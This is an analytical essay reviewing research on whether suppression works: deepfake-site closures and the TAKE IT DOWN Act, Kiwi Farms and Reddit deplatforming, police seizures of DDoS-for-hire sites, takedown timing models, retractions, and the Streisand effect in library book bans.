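MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018. It shut down on 5 May 2025, blaming a service provider that had permanently withdrawn. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The president had said he would sign it, and he did on 19 May. Nobody has confirmed a link between the bill's passage and the shutdown.

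In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened next on three other sites. They named only 4chan, the anonymous message board, and called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They collected weekly counts from November 2024 to September 2025 and treated the vote and the closure as one event.

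No other forum would make a good match for a deepfake forum, so they used a *synthetic control*, which builds a comparison by blending several imperfect ones. The method starts with a *donor pool* of units that the event should not have affected. Here the donors were other pornographic categories on the same site. The researcher then looks for weights $w_j$, none negative and together adding up to 1, that make the blend follow the affected category as closely as possible before the event:

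$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{t \le T_0}\Big(Y_{1t} - \sum_{j} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2$$

Here $Y_{1t}$ is the count for the affected category in week *t*, $Y_{jt}$ is the count for donor *j*, and $T_0$ is the last week before the event. The weights stay fixed after $T_0$, and the estimated effect in each later week is the gap between the real count and the blend.

Suppose a deepfake category had 100 posts one week and 110 the next, while one donor had 80 and 90 and another had 140 and 150. Two thirds of the first donor plus one third of the second gives exactly 100 and 110. If the donors later have 90 and 180 posts, the blend predicts 120 for the deepfake category. If the category actually had 180, the gap would be 60.

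Blends never fit perfectly, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance. In a *placebo test*, the researcher pretends that the event hit each donor in turn and repeats the calculation. For the affected category and each donor, the researcher then divides the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the affected category has the largest of the *N* ratios, the p-value is 1/*N*.

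| Site and category | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
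| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. The gap in posts equals about half the average weekly volume in Website A's deepfake category, about a third on 4chan's board and about an eighth in Website B's AI category. The 4chan board covers sexual requests of all kinds, but 86% of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read were requests for fake images of real people. Most seemed to concern private individuals, such as classmates and coworkers.

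The two null results on Website B make the increase there harder to interpret. Uploaders choose their own tags, and after the vote they may have used "AI-generated" instead of "fakes" and "celebrities". Some of the 103 extra posts would then reflect a change in tagging rather than more uploads. Because a post can carry several tags, subtracting one tag's figure from another's would not show how many.

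### How much the law and the closure explain

Website A's deepfake category began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and got similar gaps of 763 posts and 103 contributors. They suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one.

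The increase may have a simpler cause. AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout this period, which would raise activity in deepfake categories but not in the others. The donors contain little AI content, so comparing against them can't correct for this. The rerun confirms that the increase was real, but if anything it weakens the case that the vote or the closure caused it.

Even with a clean starting date, the study could not separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure. The 4chan result is also harder to interpret because an outage took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the vote. Its p-value of 0.10 is the lowest possible with ten units. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore mark the result as significant, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05, which no increase on this board, however large, could have met. *Inference for Synthetic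 Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviewed 31 papers and found that small donor pools are a common weakness of the method.

The Act may have affected the donor categories too, because it also covers authentic images posted without consent, and some of those categories may contain them. If the law deterred people from uploading such images, the synthetic control would be too low and the gap would look too big. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro assumed that the Act mainly affected the deepfake categories. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) offers a way to estimate and subtract such effects on donors.

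They also saw no sign that any of the three sites was removing deepfakes because of the law. Website A offers no way to request a removal, and posts on 4chan usually vanish before anyone could process a request. The Act gave platforms a year from its signing to set up a removal process, and the data ended before that deadline. The study therefore tested how people responded to a coming law and the closure of a well-known site, not what happens when sites take images down.

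The three growing sites also don't give a full count. Nobody measured what disappeared with MrDeepfakes, and the study has no data on views, so the total audience for deepfakes could have fallen while posting rose. The available figures suggest that users moving from MrDeepfakes don't explain all of the growth. Earlier research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes. Over the site's seven years, that is about 130 a week, less than a fifth of the gap on Website A alone. Former viewers may have started posting after they lost their usual site, or posting may have been growing anyway. Either way, the law and the closure did not visibly suppress posting on these three sites.

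### Why some communities shrank and others did not

Members differ in how much a community matters to them. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared how GreatAwakening, a QAnon community, and FatPeopleHate moved from Reddit to Voat. They estimated that 32% of GreatAwakening's members left Reddit altogether and joined Voat, against 4% of FatPeopleHate's. Among these members, those from GreatAwakening posted nearly as much on Voat as before, while those from FatPeopleHate posted considerably less. The share of toxic messages rose in both communities, from 21% to 30% in GreatAwakening and from 29% to 36% in FatPeopleHate.

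GreatAwakening's members also reconnected on Voat. About 17% of the links between people who had commented on the same Reddit posts reappeared there, far more than random mixing would produce. For FatPeopleHate, the figure was 9%, which chance could explain.

The 32% is probably too high. Monti and colleagues assumed that nearly all the extra people who joined Voat's QAnon forums in the six months after the ban came from the 24,569 who had posted in the subreddit. That would mean about 73% of those posters joined Voat. But the subreddit had more than 71,000 subscribers, and some of the new arrivals had presumably only read it. Voat had also changed between the two bans. It was tiny when FatPeopleHate arrived in 2015, but in 2018 it was larger and already had QAnon forums. Comparing two communities that moved three years apart, under such different conditions, therefore can't show whether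 a conspiracy theory binds people more tightly than a shared contempt for fat people.

Data on individuals suggest a similar pattern. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examined which members of r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate moved to their community's new site. People with varied interests on Reddit were less likely to post on the new site, while those who wrote more toxic or emotional posts were more likely to. Contact with members who had already moved did not predict who would follow, although it was linked to staying active on both sites. So a banned community seems to lose the members who have other reasons to stay on Reddit, who are roughly its casual users.

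Users may also be more likely to stay on a new site if they find their contacts there. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) found that among Twitter users who moved to Bluesky by choice, those who rebuilt their list of contacts on the first day stayed longer and posted more. However, keen users may be more likely both to rebuild their contacts quickly and to stay active. People may also stay because they cannot return to the old site. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that among verified users of Gettr, another Twitter rival, those banned from Twitter were more active and stayed longer than similar users who could still use Twitter.

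The_Donald's posting fell by more than half when it moved off Reddit, even though it had a working site and had pinned directions to it. Reddit had been supplying it with casual visitors, and a standalone site gets few. Parler's audience held up after Parler closed, and its users had already sought out one fringe service and had several others open to them. Part of the contrast comes from the measurements, because The_Donald's decline was measured in posts at one destination and Parler's audience in visits across many. Nobody has measured both communities both ways.

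The deepfake sites differ from all of these because their users need very little from one another. A person who wants a fake picture of a coworker only has to find one board where a stranger will make it, not rebuild a circle of friends.

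## Seizures and service cut-offs against whole sites

A website with its own servers still depends on other companies. It needs a registrar to keep its web address working, a host, network operators to carry its traffic, and usually a firm that protects it from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with traffic until nobody can reach it. Any of these companies can refuse to serve it, and police with a court order can seize its address. MrDeepfakes said it closed because one provider withdrew service, but Kiwi Farms lost several providers in 2022 and came back.

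### Kiwi Farms

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms harassed people they disliked, many of them transgender, disabled or autistic, and published their personal details. Some victims killed themselves. *No Easy Way Out* reports that PayPal, Visa and Mastercard cut the forum off in 2016, and that hundreds of hosting companies banned it between 2014 and 2019, without affecting its overall activity. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in Ontario that a trans activist had committed murders, and an armed team went to her home. She then started a Twitter campaign urging companies to drop the forum.

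| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from DDoS attacks for years, withdrew |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor that had taken over, withdrew |
| 6 September | hCaptcha, which screens out automated visitors, withdrew |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the forum's next protection firm, withdrew |
| 19–26 September | The forum was completely offline |
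| 23–29 October | The forum was offline again after large network operators blocked its traffic |

Three days before it dropped the forum, Cloudflare argued that courts, not public opinion, should decide such cases. It changed its mind because it thought the threats were escalating faster than the legal process could move. It also predicted that dropping the forum would only slow the site down for a while, which proved about right.

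The owner still had the forum's software and data, so he only needed a new way to connect them to the internet. The administrators built their own defence against automated traffic, moved the site to a hosting company the owner had founded, and found other network operators to carry it. Meanwhile, they used Telegram to tell members where to find the forum. Members also talked there, and at times in October and November the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. Most of the discussion on Telegram moved back to the forum once it was stable.

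At the end of 2022, Kiwi Farms had about half as many posts, active users and visits as before. Activity on its closest rival, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly, so a general decline in such forums is an unlikely explanation. But the measurement covers only two months after the final recovery. Kiwi Farms later returned to its old level of activity, then spent May to July 2023 mainly on the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach.

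### Who left and who stayed

The researchers defined the core as the most active 9% of members, who had written about 80% of the posts. After Cloudflare withdrew, 49% of the core posted again, compared with about 13% of the casual members. The core members who stayed wrote about 3 posts a day each, down from 3.5, so the forum shrank mainly because people left.

Both percentages overstate the effect of the cut-offs. The two groups together contain all 57,589 accounts that had posted since the data began in January 2013, so someone who posted twice in 2015 and then lost interest counts as a casual member who left. Probably well over half of the core members who were still active in the summer of 2022 stayed.

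The forum also gained 1,488 newcomers. In the first two weeks, the toxicity of their posts rose to 2 to 2.5 times its initial level, well above that of existing members, then gradually fell to the existing members' level. The newcomers joined during a public fight over the forum's survival, so the rise may reflect the kind of people such a fight attracts.

An invented forum with rounded versions of the Kiwi Farms rates shows why it matters who leaves.

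| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Casual members | 900 | 117 |
| Core members | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 167 |
| Core's share of members | 10% | 30% |

Membership falls by 83%, and if every member does the same amount of harm, so does total harm. If a core member does 20 times as much harm as a casual one, which is roughly the ratio of their posts on Kiwi Farms, total harm falls by 61%. If core members do all the harm, it falls by 50%.

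The result is worse still if a single attack would be a disaster. Suppose each core member independently has a 2% chance of carrying one out, and casual members have none. With *n* core members, the chance of at least one attack is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

The chance of disaster is 87% with 100 members and 64% with 50. So a campaign that removes five sixths of the members lowers that chance by only about a quarter, and by less if the most dangerous members are also the most determined to stay. Nobody knows how the real campaign affected harassment, because the researchers had no data on complaints or police reports.

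### Seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Police campaigns against DDoS-for-hire sites, or "booters", are a closer parallel to withholding hazardous research, because these sites supply a technical capability and not just a place to talk. A booter launches DDoS attacks for subscribers, who need little technical skill and pay as little as a few dollars a month. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes, which can be enough to knock a home connection or an unprotected website offline. Many customers are teenagers who want to beat an opponent in an online game or disrupt a school exam. Operators claim to be testing whether websites can withstand heavy traffic.

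*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two rounds of seizures by Operation PowerOFF, an international police campaign. Some of the researchers had helped the police identify the largest booters. They also hosted the warning page shown at the seized addresses, so they could count the people who still tried to visit.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
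| Booters using them | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Change in global attacks | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already come back once, so police were mostly dealing with operators who had shown that they could recover. This may help explain why the May seizures look like a complete failure. The nine had also become quicker, typically getting a new address working an hour after registering it, compared with eight hours for the booters that returned in December.

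The 25 booters that returned closely resembled the old sites but attracted 80–90% less traffic. That figure seems to compare their traffic with that of all 48 booters police had seized, so part of the drop comes from sites that never came back. Even so, operators clearly found it much easier to restore a site than to win back its customers.

The effect on attacks is harder to estimate, because attacks also vary with the season. Vu and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a type of interrupted time series that suits highly variable counts. In simplified form, it models the logarithm of the expected number of attacks in week *t*:

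$$\log E(Y_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + S_t + \gamma W_t$$

Here $S_t$ adjusts for the time of year, and $W_t$ is 1 in the weeks when the seizures may have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The estimated percentage change is $100(e^{\gamma} - 1)$, so a coefficient of −0.4991 means a fall of 39%.

The researchers also estimated a change for Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. The last two columns below convert their coefficients into percentages.

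| Source of weekly count | Before and after the December 2022 seizures | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot, another such network | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout, a security company: attack types common among booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
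| Netscout: other attack types | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1%, not significant | −20% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9%, not significant |

The Hopscotch measure and Netscout's count of booter-type attacks fell about as much a year earlier, without any seizures. The data include only two Christmases, which gives the model little basis for separating a seasonal dip from an effect of the seizures. Vu and colleagues suggest that the fall may be an upper bound on the seizures' effect. The seizures probably had some effect, since all four datasets show a significant fall in December 2022 and only two do in December 2021.

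The number of attacks recovered even though the returning booters did not regain their visitors. Two booters that accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures, and new small ones opened. Customers could also try other booters, and about a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had been used to visit more than one seized site. Some customers seem not to have noticed the seizures, because automated orders for attacks kept arriving at the seized sites for months.

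### Deterring the customers

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters before the December 2022 seizures, expecting customers to look for replacements. People who registered saw a warning that DDoS attacks are illegal, and officers later visited a few of them. The fake sites received 7,001 visits over two months, peaking at 1,234 on 30 December, but were mostly inactive about a week later.

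The NCA's fake booter sites were also meant to make customers distrust other booters. After the NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023, members of Hack Forums, a popular hacking site, warned each other about police traps. Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest there than five years earlier, when members had mostly dismissed British police as incompetent, but they had only a small number of posts to go on. Because the fake sites ran alongside the seizures, nobody can tell how many attacks the fake sites prevented.

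An earlier NCA campaign is easier to assess because it covered only one country. From late December 2017 to June 2018, people in Britain who searched Google for booters saw adverts warning them that DDoS attacks are illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, assuming that many attackers live in the same country as their victims.

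| Slope of the trend in attacks | During 2017 | During the adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

Attacks on Britain stopped growing for the six months of the campaign, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before. Attacks on Britain then spiked in August and began to grow again. Preventing six months of growth for so little money would be an impressive result, even though the adverts did not reduce attacks below their earlier level.

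The adverts may not explain the whole effect. A British court sentenced a teenager over the vDOS booter on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began, and Collier and colleagues found a three-week fall in attacks on Britain after the sentencing. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that the NCA was also visiting potential offenders at home during this period, and those visits were probably more memorable than the adverts.

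Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns, run in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They used difference-in-differences, comparing each country with three or four others that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks were 36% lower than the comparison predicted during the Portuguese campaign, but 30% higher than predicted during one Dutch campaign. A police warning seems unlikely to cause more attacks, so something else may explain the Dutch rise, and the same could be true of the Portuguese fall.

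These results do not rule out a useful effect, because in four of the five campaigns without a significant result, the margin of error includes a fall of at least a fifth. Attackers abroad would also not have seen the adverts, and an unpublished analysis of one booter found that only 48% of its attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country. Still, the British result, though promising, now looks more like an exception than evidence of a dependable method.

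Police have kept using warnings, on a larger scale. In April 2026, Operation PowerOFF took down 53 web addresses, and authorities sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Paganini's *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) reports that police had obtained databases with more than 3 million user accounts. American and Dutch agencies also bought search adverts. These figures don't measure the operation's effect on attacks.

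### What made the effects last or fade

*No Easy Way Out* attributes much of Kiwi Farms' resilience to its owner, who had the skill to rebuild the site and remained free to do so. He had publicly denounced members' crimes, which made a criminal case against him harder. By contrast, the FBI arrested the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, and that site did not recover. Its customers still wanted drugs, however, and the trade moved to several smaller markets.

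The owner of an independent site can restore everything from a backup on another server, whereas Reddit controls the data of any forum it closes and can make the removal permanent. Booter operators had even less to restore, because their customers wanted working attacks and didn't need an archive of conversations. Some operators also kept spare web addresses ready.

Repeated action can wear a site down, but it also gives the operator practice in responding. American companies had registered 88% of the addresses that police seized in December 2022 and 69% of those seized in May 2023, which suggests that some operators had switched to companies that American courts could not easily reach. The campaigners against Kiwi Farms lost energy before its administrators did, posting nearly 900 tweets on 25 August but fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later. When the forum went offline, the activist who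 had started the campaign declared it dead and moved on.

The police have been more persistent, with mixed results. Another round in December 2024 took down 27 booters. In September 2026, the US Justice Department seized the booter NightmareStresser, nearly four years after seizing another of its addresses. Experts estimated that it had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). The department acknowledges in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026) that booters "have continued to proliferate" in recent years.

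Making booters harder to find and trust may do more lasting damage than taking down their websites. The October 2016 closure of the Hack Forums section where booters advertised had the longest worldwide effect of the interventions that Collier and colleagues measured. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, compared with 32% for 10 weeks after the FBI seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators in December 2018. When police took down a single large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

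Customers of a seized booter had to find its new address, open another account and decide whether the site was now a police trap. Many seem to have given up on that booter, and some operators left the business. Vu and colleagues argue that if police kept adding such obstacles, DDoS attacks might change from a mass-market crime to one committed by skilled individuals. They would count that as a policy success.

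## How fast removal must be to matter

A booter's customers come back week after week, so police can seize it late and still disrupt most of its future business. A social media post gets most of its attention on the day it appears, so a takedown two days later may protect hardly anyone, even if it is complete and permanent.

### Facebook around the Capitol riot

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied about two million Facebook posts published between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021 by 2,551 American news publishers, some of them known for misinformation. Outsiders could not see how many people viewed a post, so the researchers counted *engagement*, meaning reactions such as likes, shares and top-level comments. To estimate how much engagement a takedown had prevented, they looked at how much surviving posts from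 the same page usually gained after reaching the age at which the removed post was taken down.

Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours.

| When the posts disappeared | Posts | Predicted engagement prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 January | 3,843 | 21.2% |
| 4–11 January | 1,171 | 25.8% |
| 12 January or later | 2,300 | 14.9% |
| 12 January or later, and over 30 hours old | 1,075 | 0.6% |

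In the weeks before the riot, the median removed post stayed up for about 21 hours. On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove "Stop the Steal" content, and then seems to have applied the new rules to old posts. The 1,075 posts in the last row had already drawn 2.5 million engagements, so removing them had almost no effect.

Before 4 January, only 61 of the removed posts had gone viral, but they accounted for 45% of the engagement with all removed posts. Facebook was slightly slower to remove them than ordinary posts. In the hour before the typical takedown, a viral post gained 1,583 engagements and an ordinary one 7.5. Removing one viral post an hour sooner would therefore have prevented about as much engagement as removing 200 ordinary posts an hour sooner.

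The data came from daily checks, which create errors in both directions. Posts that Facebook removed within hours may never have entered the data, which would make its moderation look worse than it was. But a post could also have stayed up for most of a day after the last check that found it, which would make the moderation look better. The researchers also could not see who had deleted a post, although the timing suggests it was mostly Facebook. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on posts from mid-2023, checking them every two or six hours. It estimated that takedowns prevented 24–30% of engagement, so neither the crisis nor the daily checks seems to explain the low figure.

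### From 30 hours to a half-life

A post's *half-life* is the time it takes to collect half of its eventual engagement. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the engagement still to come shrinks by the same proportion every hour. With a half-life of *h* hours, the share still to come after *t* hours is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If 10% of the engagement remains after 30 hours, *h* is 30 divided by $\log_2 10$, or about 9 hours. A takedown after 24 hours then prevents about 16% of the engagement, and one after 48 hours prevents 2.5%. At 21 hours the formula gives 20%, close to the 21.2% that Goldstein and colleagues estimated. The match is partly luck, because their figure averages over takedowns at many ages.

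Real posts gain engagement faster at first than the nine-hour curve predicts, and more slowly later. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that the median post in the 2023 data took three hours to reach half of its engagement, but posts had collected only 83.5% after 48 hours. No single half-life fits both figures, because an exponential curve with a three-hour half-life would leave almost no engagement to come after two days, while one that fits the 48-hour figure has a half-life of about 18 hours. A platform therefore has less time to prevent most of the engagement than the nine-hour curve implies, but a late takedown is slightly more useful.

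Data on actual views show the same long tail. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, tracked the views of about 5,000 tweets and found a median half-life of about 80 minutes. The rate of new views fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since posting, so a tweet gains about as many views between 10 and 20 hours after posting as between 1 and 2 hours. The total never quite levels off, so the half-life depends on when the researchers stop counting, which here was after 24 hours. About 5% of tweets gained over 50% more views in the next two days, so a removal deadline based on the median tweet would be wrong for them.

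### When each post triggers others

Someone who sees a harmful post may write another, which prompts more in turn. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, represent this with a *self-exciting* model, in which every post temporarily raises the rate at which new ones appear. They fitted it to tweets from late 2022 with the hashtags #climatescam and #americafirst. The rate of new posts at time *t* is

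$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t} \kappa\, m_i^{\beta}\,(t-t_i+c)^{-(1+\theta)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which people post without prompting. Each earlier post, made at time $t_i$ by someone with $m_i$ followers, adds to that rate. Its contribution depends on the quality of the post ($\kappa$), how much followers matter ($\beta$) and how quickly people forget the post ($\theta$). The constant *c* is the short wait before anyone reacts, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at 30 seconds.

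Two quantities derived from these parameters determine how fast removal must be to matter. The *potential harm*, $n^*$, is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post triggers directly, like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. The half-life, $c(2^{1/\theta}-1)$, is the time it takes for half of those direct responses to appear. If $n^*$ is 0.75, each post triggers 0.75 others on average, which trigger 0.75 × 0.75 more, and so on, so the whole chain averages 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including the original.

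Suppose moderators remove a post at age $\Delta$, when a share *s* of its direct responses is still to come. The number of direct responses falls to $n^*_\Delta$, and the whole chain shrinks by a proportion $\chi$:

$$s = \left(\frac{c}{c+\Delta}\right)^{\theta} \qquad n^*_\Delta = n^*(1-s) \qquad \chi = 1-\frac{1-n^*}{1-n^*_\Delta}$$

The table uses the median values for each hashtag. The third row and the seven-day figure come from putting those medians into the equations.

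| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Half-life | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Direct responses still to come after 24 hours | 14% | 19% |
| Reduction from removal at 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| Latest removal that gives a 20% reduction | About 7 days | 2.2 hours |

The #climatescam posts spread faster, so a takedown at 24 hours prevents a smaller share of their direct responses. It still achieves more overall, because each response it prevents would have started a longer chain. The average chain shrinks from 4 posts to 2.8 for #climatescam, but only from 1.8 to 1.5 for #americafirst. For some of the most viral content, with a potential harm above 0.8, the reduction exceeds 50%. The paper describes $\chi$ as the share of triggered posts avoided, but its formula also counts the original post, which no takedown can prevent. Excluding that post would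 raise the reductions to 39% for #climatescam and 30% for #americafirst.

Schneider and Rizoiu are more hopeful than Goldstein and colleagues, concluding that removal within 24 hours can work even on Twitter. One reason for the difference is that Goldstein and colleagues' Facebook study counted engagement only with the removed post and ignored any posts it inspired. Another is that in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, a post's influence fades slowly. If it faded exponentially with a half-life of minutes, removal after a day would prevent almost nothing.

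The most important reason is probably the assumption that moderators also remove every harmful response 24 hours after it appears. Removing only the original #climatescam post would shrink the chain by 10% instead of 29%. Facebook's record is a better guide to what a platform achieves, while the model shows what thorough enforcement might add.

### How long platforms take

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured delays on five platforms using a public database of moderation decisions to which platforms must report under the European Union's Digital Services Act. They estimated the average time from posting to removal for all 2024 takedowns that platforms had explicitly attributed to illegal content.

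| Platform | Takedowns | Average delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 |

The YouTube figure mostly reflects copyright disputes, which made up 92% of its cases. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days, and TikTok removed content that endangered children in about one day. Platforms attribute more than 99% of their takedowns to breaches of their own rules rather than of the law, so these delays may not be typical of moderation in general.

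Platforms often act within a day of a complaint, so the content probably spends much of its time online before anyone reports it. A legal deadline that starts with the complaint cannot shorten that earlier delay. Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as the current European deadline, but Truong and colleagues point out that the Act only requires platforms to act "expeditiously".

To estimate the effect of the delays, Truong and colleagues simulated 10,006 accounts connected like real Twitter users. At each step, an account could post something, reshare an item from its feed or do nothing. Accounts were more likely to reshare items that were appealing, recent and popular. A takedown deleted the item from every feed. The researchers compared runs with and without takedowns on three measures: prevalence (the average share of feeds taken up by illegal content), impressions (how many times users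 saw such content) and reach (how many different users saw any).

Takedowns cut prevalence, impressions and reach by 95–100% when the average delay was under nine hours. At an average delay of one day, they cut impressions and reach by about 60%. Their effect on prevalence faded more slowly but was negligible beyond 46 days. By that standard, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube removed illegal content too late to affect how much of it was circulating.

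The 60% is far higher than the 16% from the nine-hour curve, partly because an *average* delay of 24 hours includes many takedowns within the first few hours. On the same curve, takedowns at random times averaging 24 hours would prevent 35% of engagement. Deleting every reshared copy at once also raises the figure. The simulation assumes that illegal content is as appealing as legal content and that all of it is equally easy to detect. Its precise thresholds are therefore less reliable than the general pattern that most of the benefit comes from acting within hours.

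### Attention fades, but a copied method still works

All these studies measure attention, as engagement, further posts or simulated views. Attention is a sensible measure for a false rumour about an election, which does more harm the more people see it and matters much less after the election. But a jailbreak that someone saved on the first afternoon keeps working until the developer fixes the flaw, even if few people are still talking about it.

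The deadline for this kind of material is much shorter. Take the earlier case of five people able and willing to misuse a published method, and suppose that each finds it independently at a random time that follows the nine-hour curve. The chance that a takedown at time *t* comes before all five is

$$S(t)^5 = 2^{-5t/h}$$

A takedown after 24 hours has about a 0.01% chance of stopping all five. For a 50% chance, it would have to come within 1 hour 48 minutes, and for a 99% chance, within about a minute and a half. These figures are optimistic, because committed users may be watching for such material, and anyone who gets it can pass it on.

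### Before publication and after it

The most effective moderation on platforms may be the kind that outsiders never see. Goldstein and colleagues note that Facebook claims to delete up to 90% of content that breaks its rules before anyone is likely to have seen it. Their data contain only what survived this early deletion. Withholding a research result similarly acts before the public can see it.

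Retractions have done little to reduce online attention to papers. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) compared 3,851 retracted papers with similar papers from the same journals and found that the retracted papers had received more attention after publication. By the time they were retracted, interest in the findings had run out and people were mainly discussing the retraction.

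Scientific use lasts longer than online attention. Pfeffer and colleagues cite older studies that put the half-life of scientific literature at between 3 and 12 years, so a retraction within months could still affect most of a paper's later use. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that after retraction, highly cited papers lost more citations, relative to similar papers, than little-cited papers did. But scientists stop citing a retracted paper because they no longer trust it. A working attack method is dangerous because it is correct, so withdrawing it as dangerous would tell readers that it works.

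Withdrawing a paper may not remove its text. On the preprint server arXiv, authors can delete a submission before its public announcement, but not afterwards (*Withdrawing an article*). A later withdrawal adds a new version marked as withdrawn and leaves the full text of earlier versions available. If an author withdraws a hazardous protocol the morning after it is announced, anyone can still open it from the submission history.

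Removing material fast enough to matter also leads to mistakes. Truong and colleagues warn that tight deadlines encourage platforms to remove lawful content, and France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline partly because it left no time for a judge to decide. If a lab takes a week before publication to decide whether to withhold a method, it loses only that week, or longer if defenders need an embargo. If it publishes first and then takes a week to decide, most of the people it was worried about will probably already have the method.

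## When suppression draws attention

A late takedown can draw attention to the material, because people see that somebody thought it worth removing. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house on a website documenting the Californian coast. Before she sued, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her own lawyers. Over the next month, more than 420,000 people visited the site.

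Suppression can also backfire without publicity. People who lose something they use every day may learn to get round the restriction, and then find they can get round others too. Or they may resent whoever imposed it and become more hostile or less cooperative.

When suppression attracts publicity, its effect depends on whether the extra interest outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the material. If suppression multiplies the number of people looking by *k* and each person's chance of finding the material by *q*, the number who obtain it is multiplied by *kq*, so the material's reach increases when *kq* is above 1. For example, if ten times as many people look but each is only a twentieth as likely to succeed, half as many obtain the material as before. If each is half as likely to succeed, five times as many obtain it.

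### Banned books

The best recent measurement of the Streisand effect comes from American libraries. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses a large library supplier's loan records for 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and public libraries were removing many books, often ones about race, gender or sexuality. Because the books were banned at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences. They compared 25 banned books with 349 others that people had borrowed about as often before the bans.

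After its first ban, a book's loans rose by an average of 12% relative to the comparison books. Loans rose by 11.2% even in states without bans. The whole increase came from books by lesser-known authors, and those with the most exposure on Twitter gained more than the rest. Both patterns suggest that the bans worked as advertising, which helps little-known books more.

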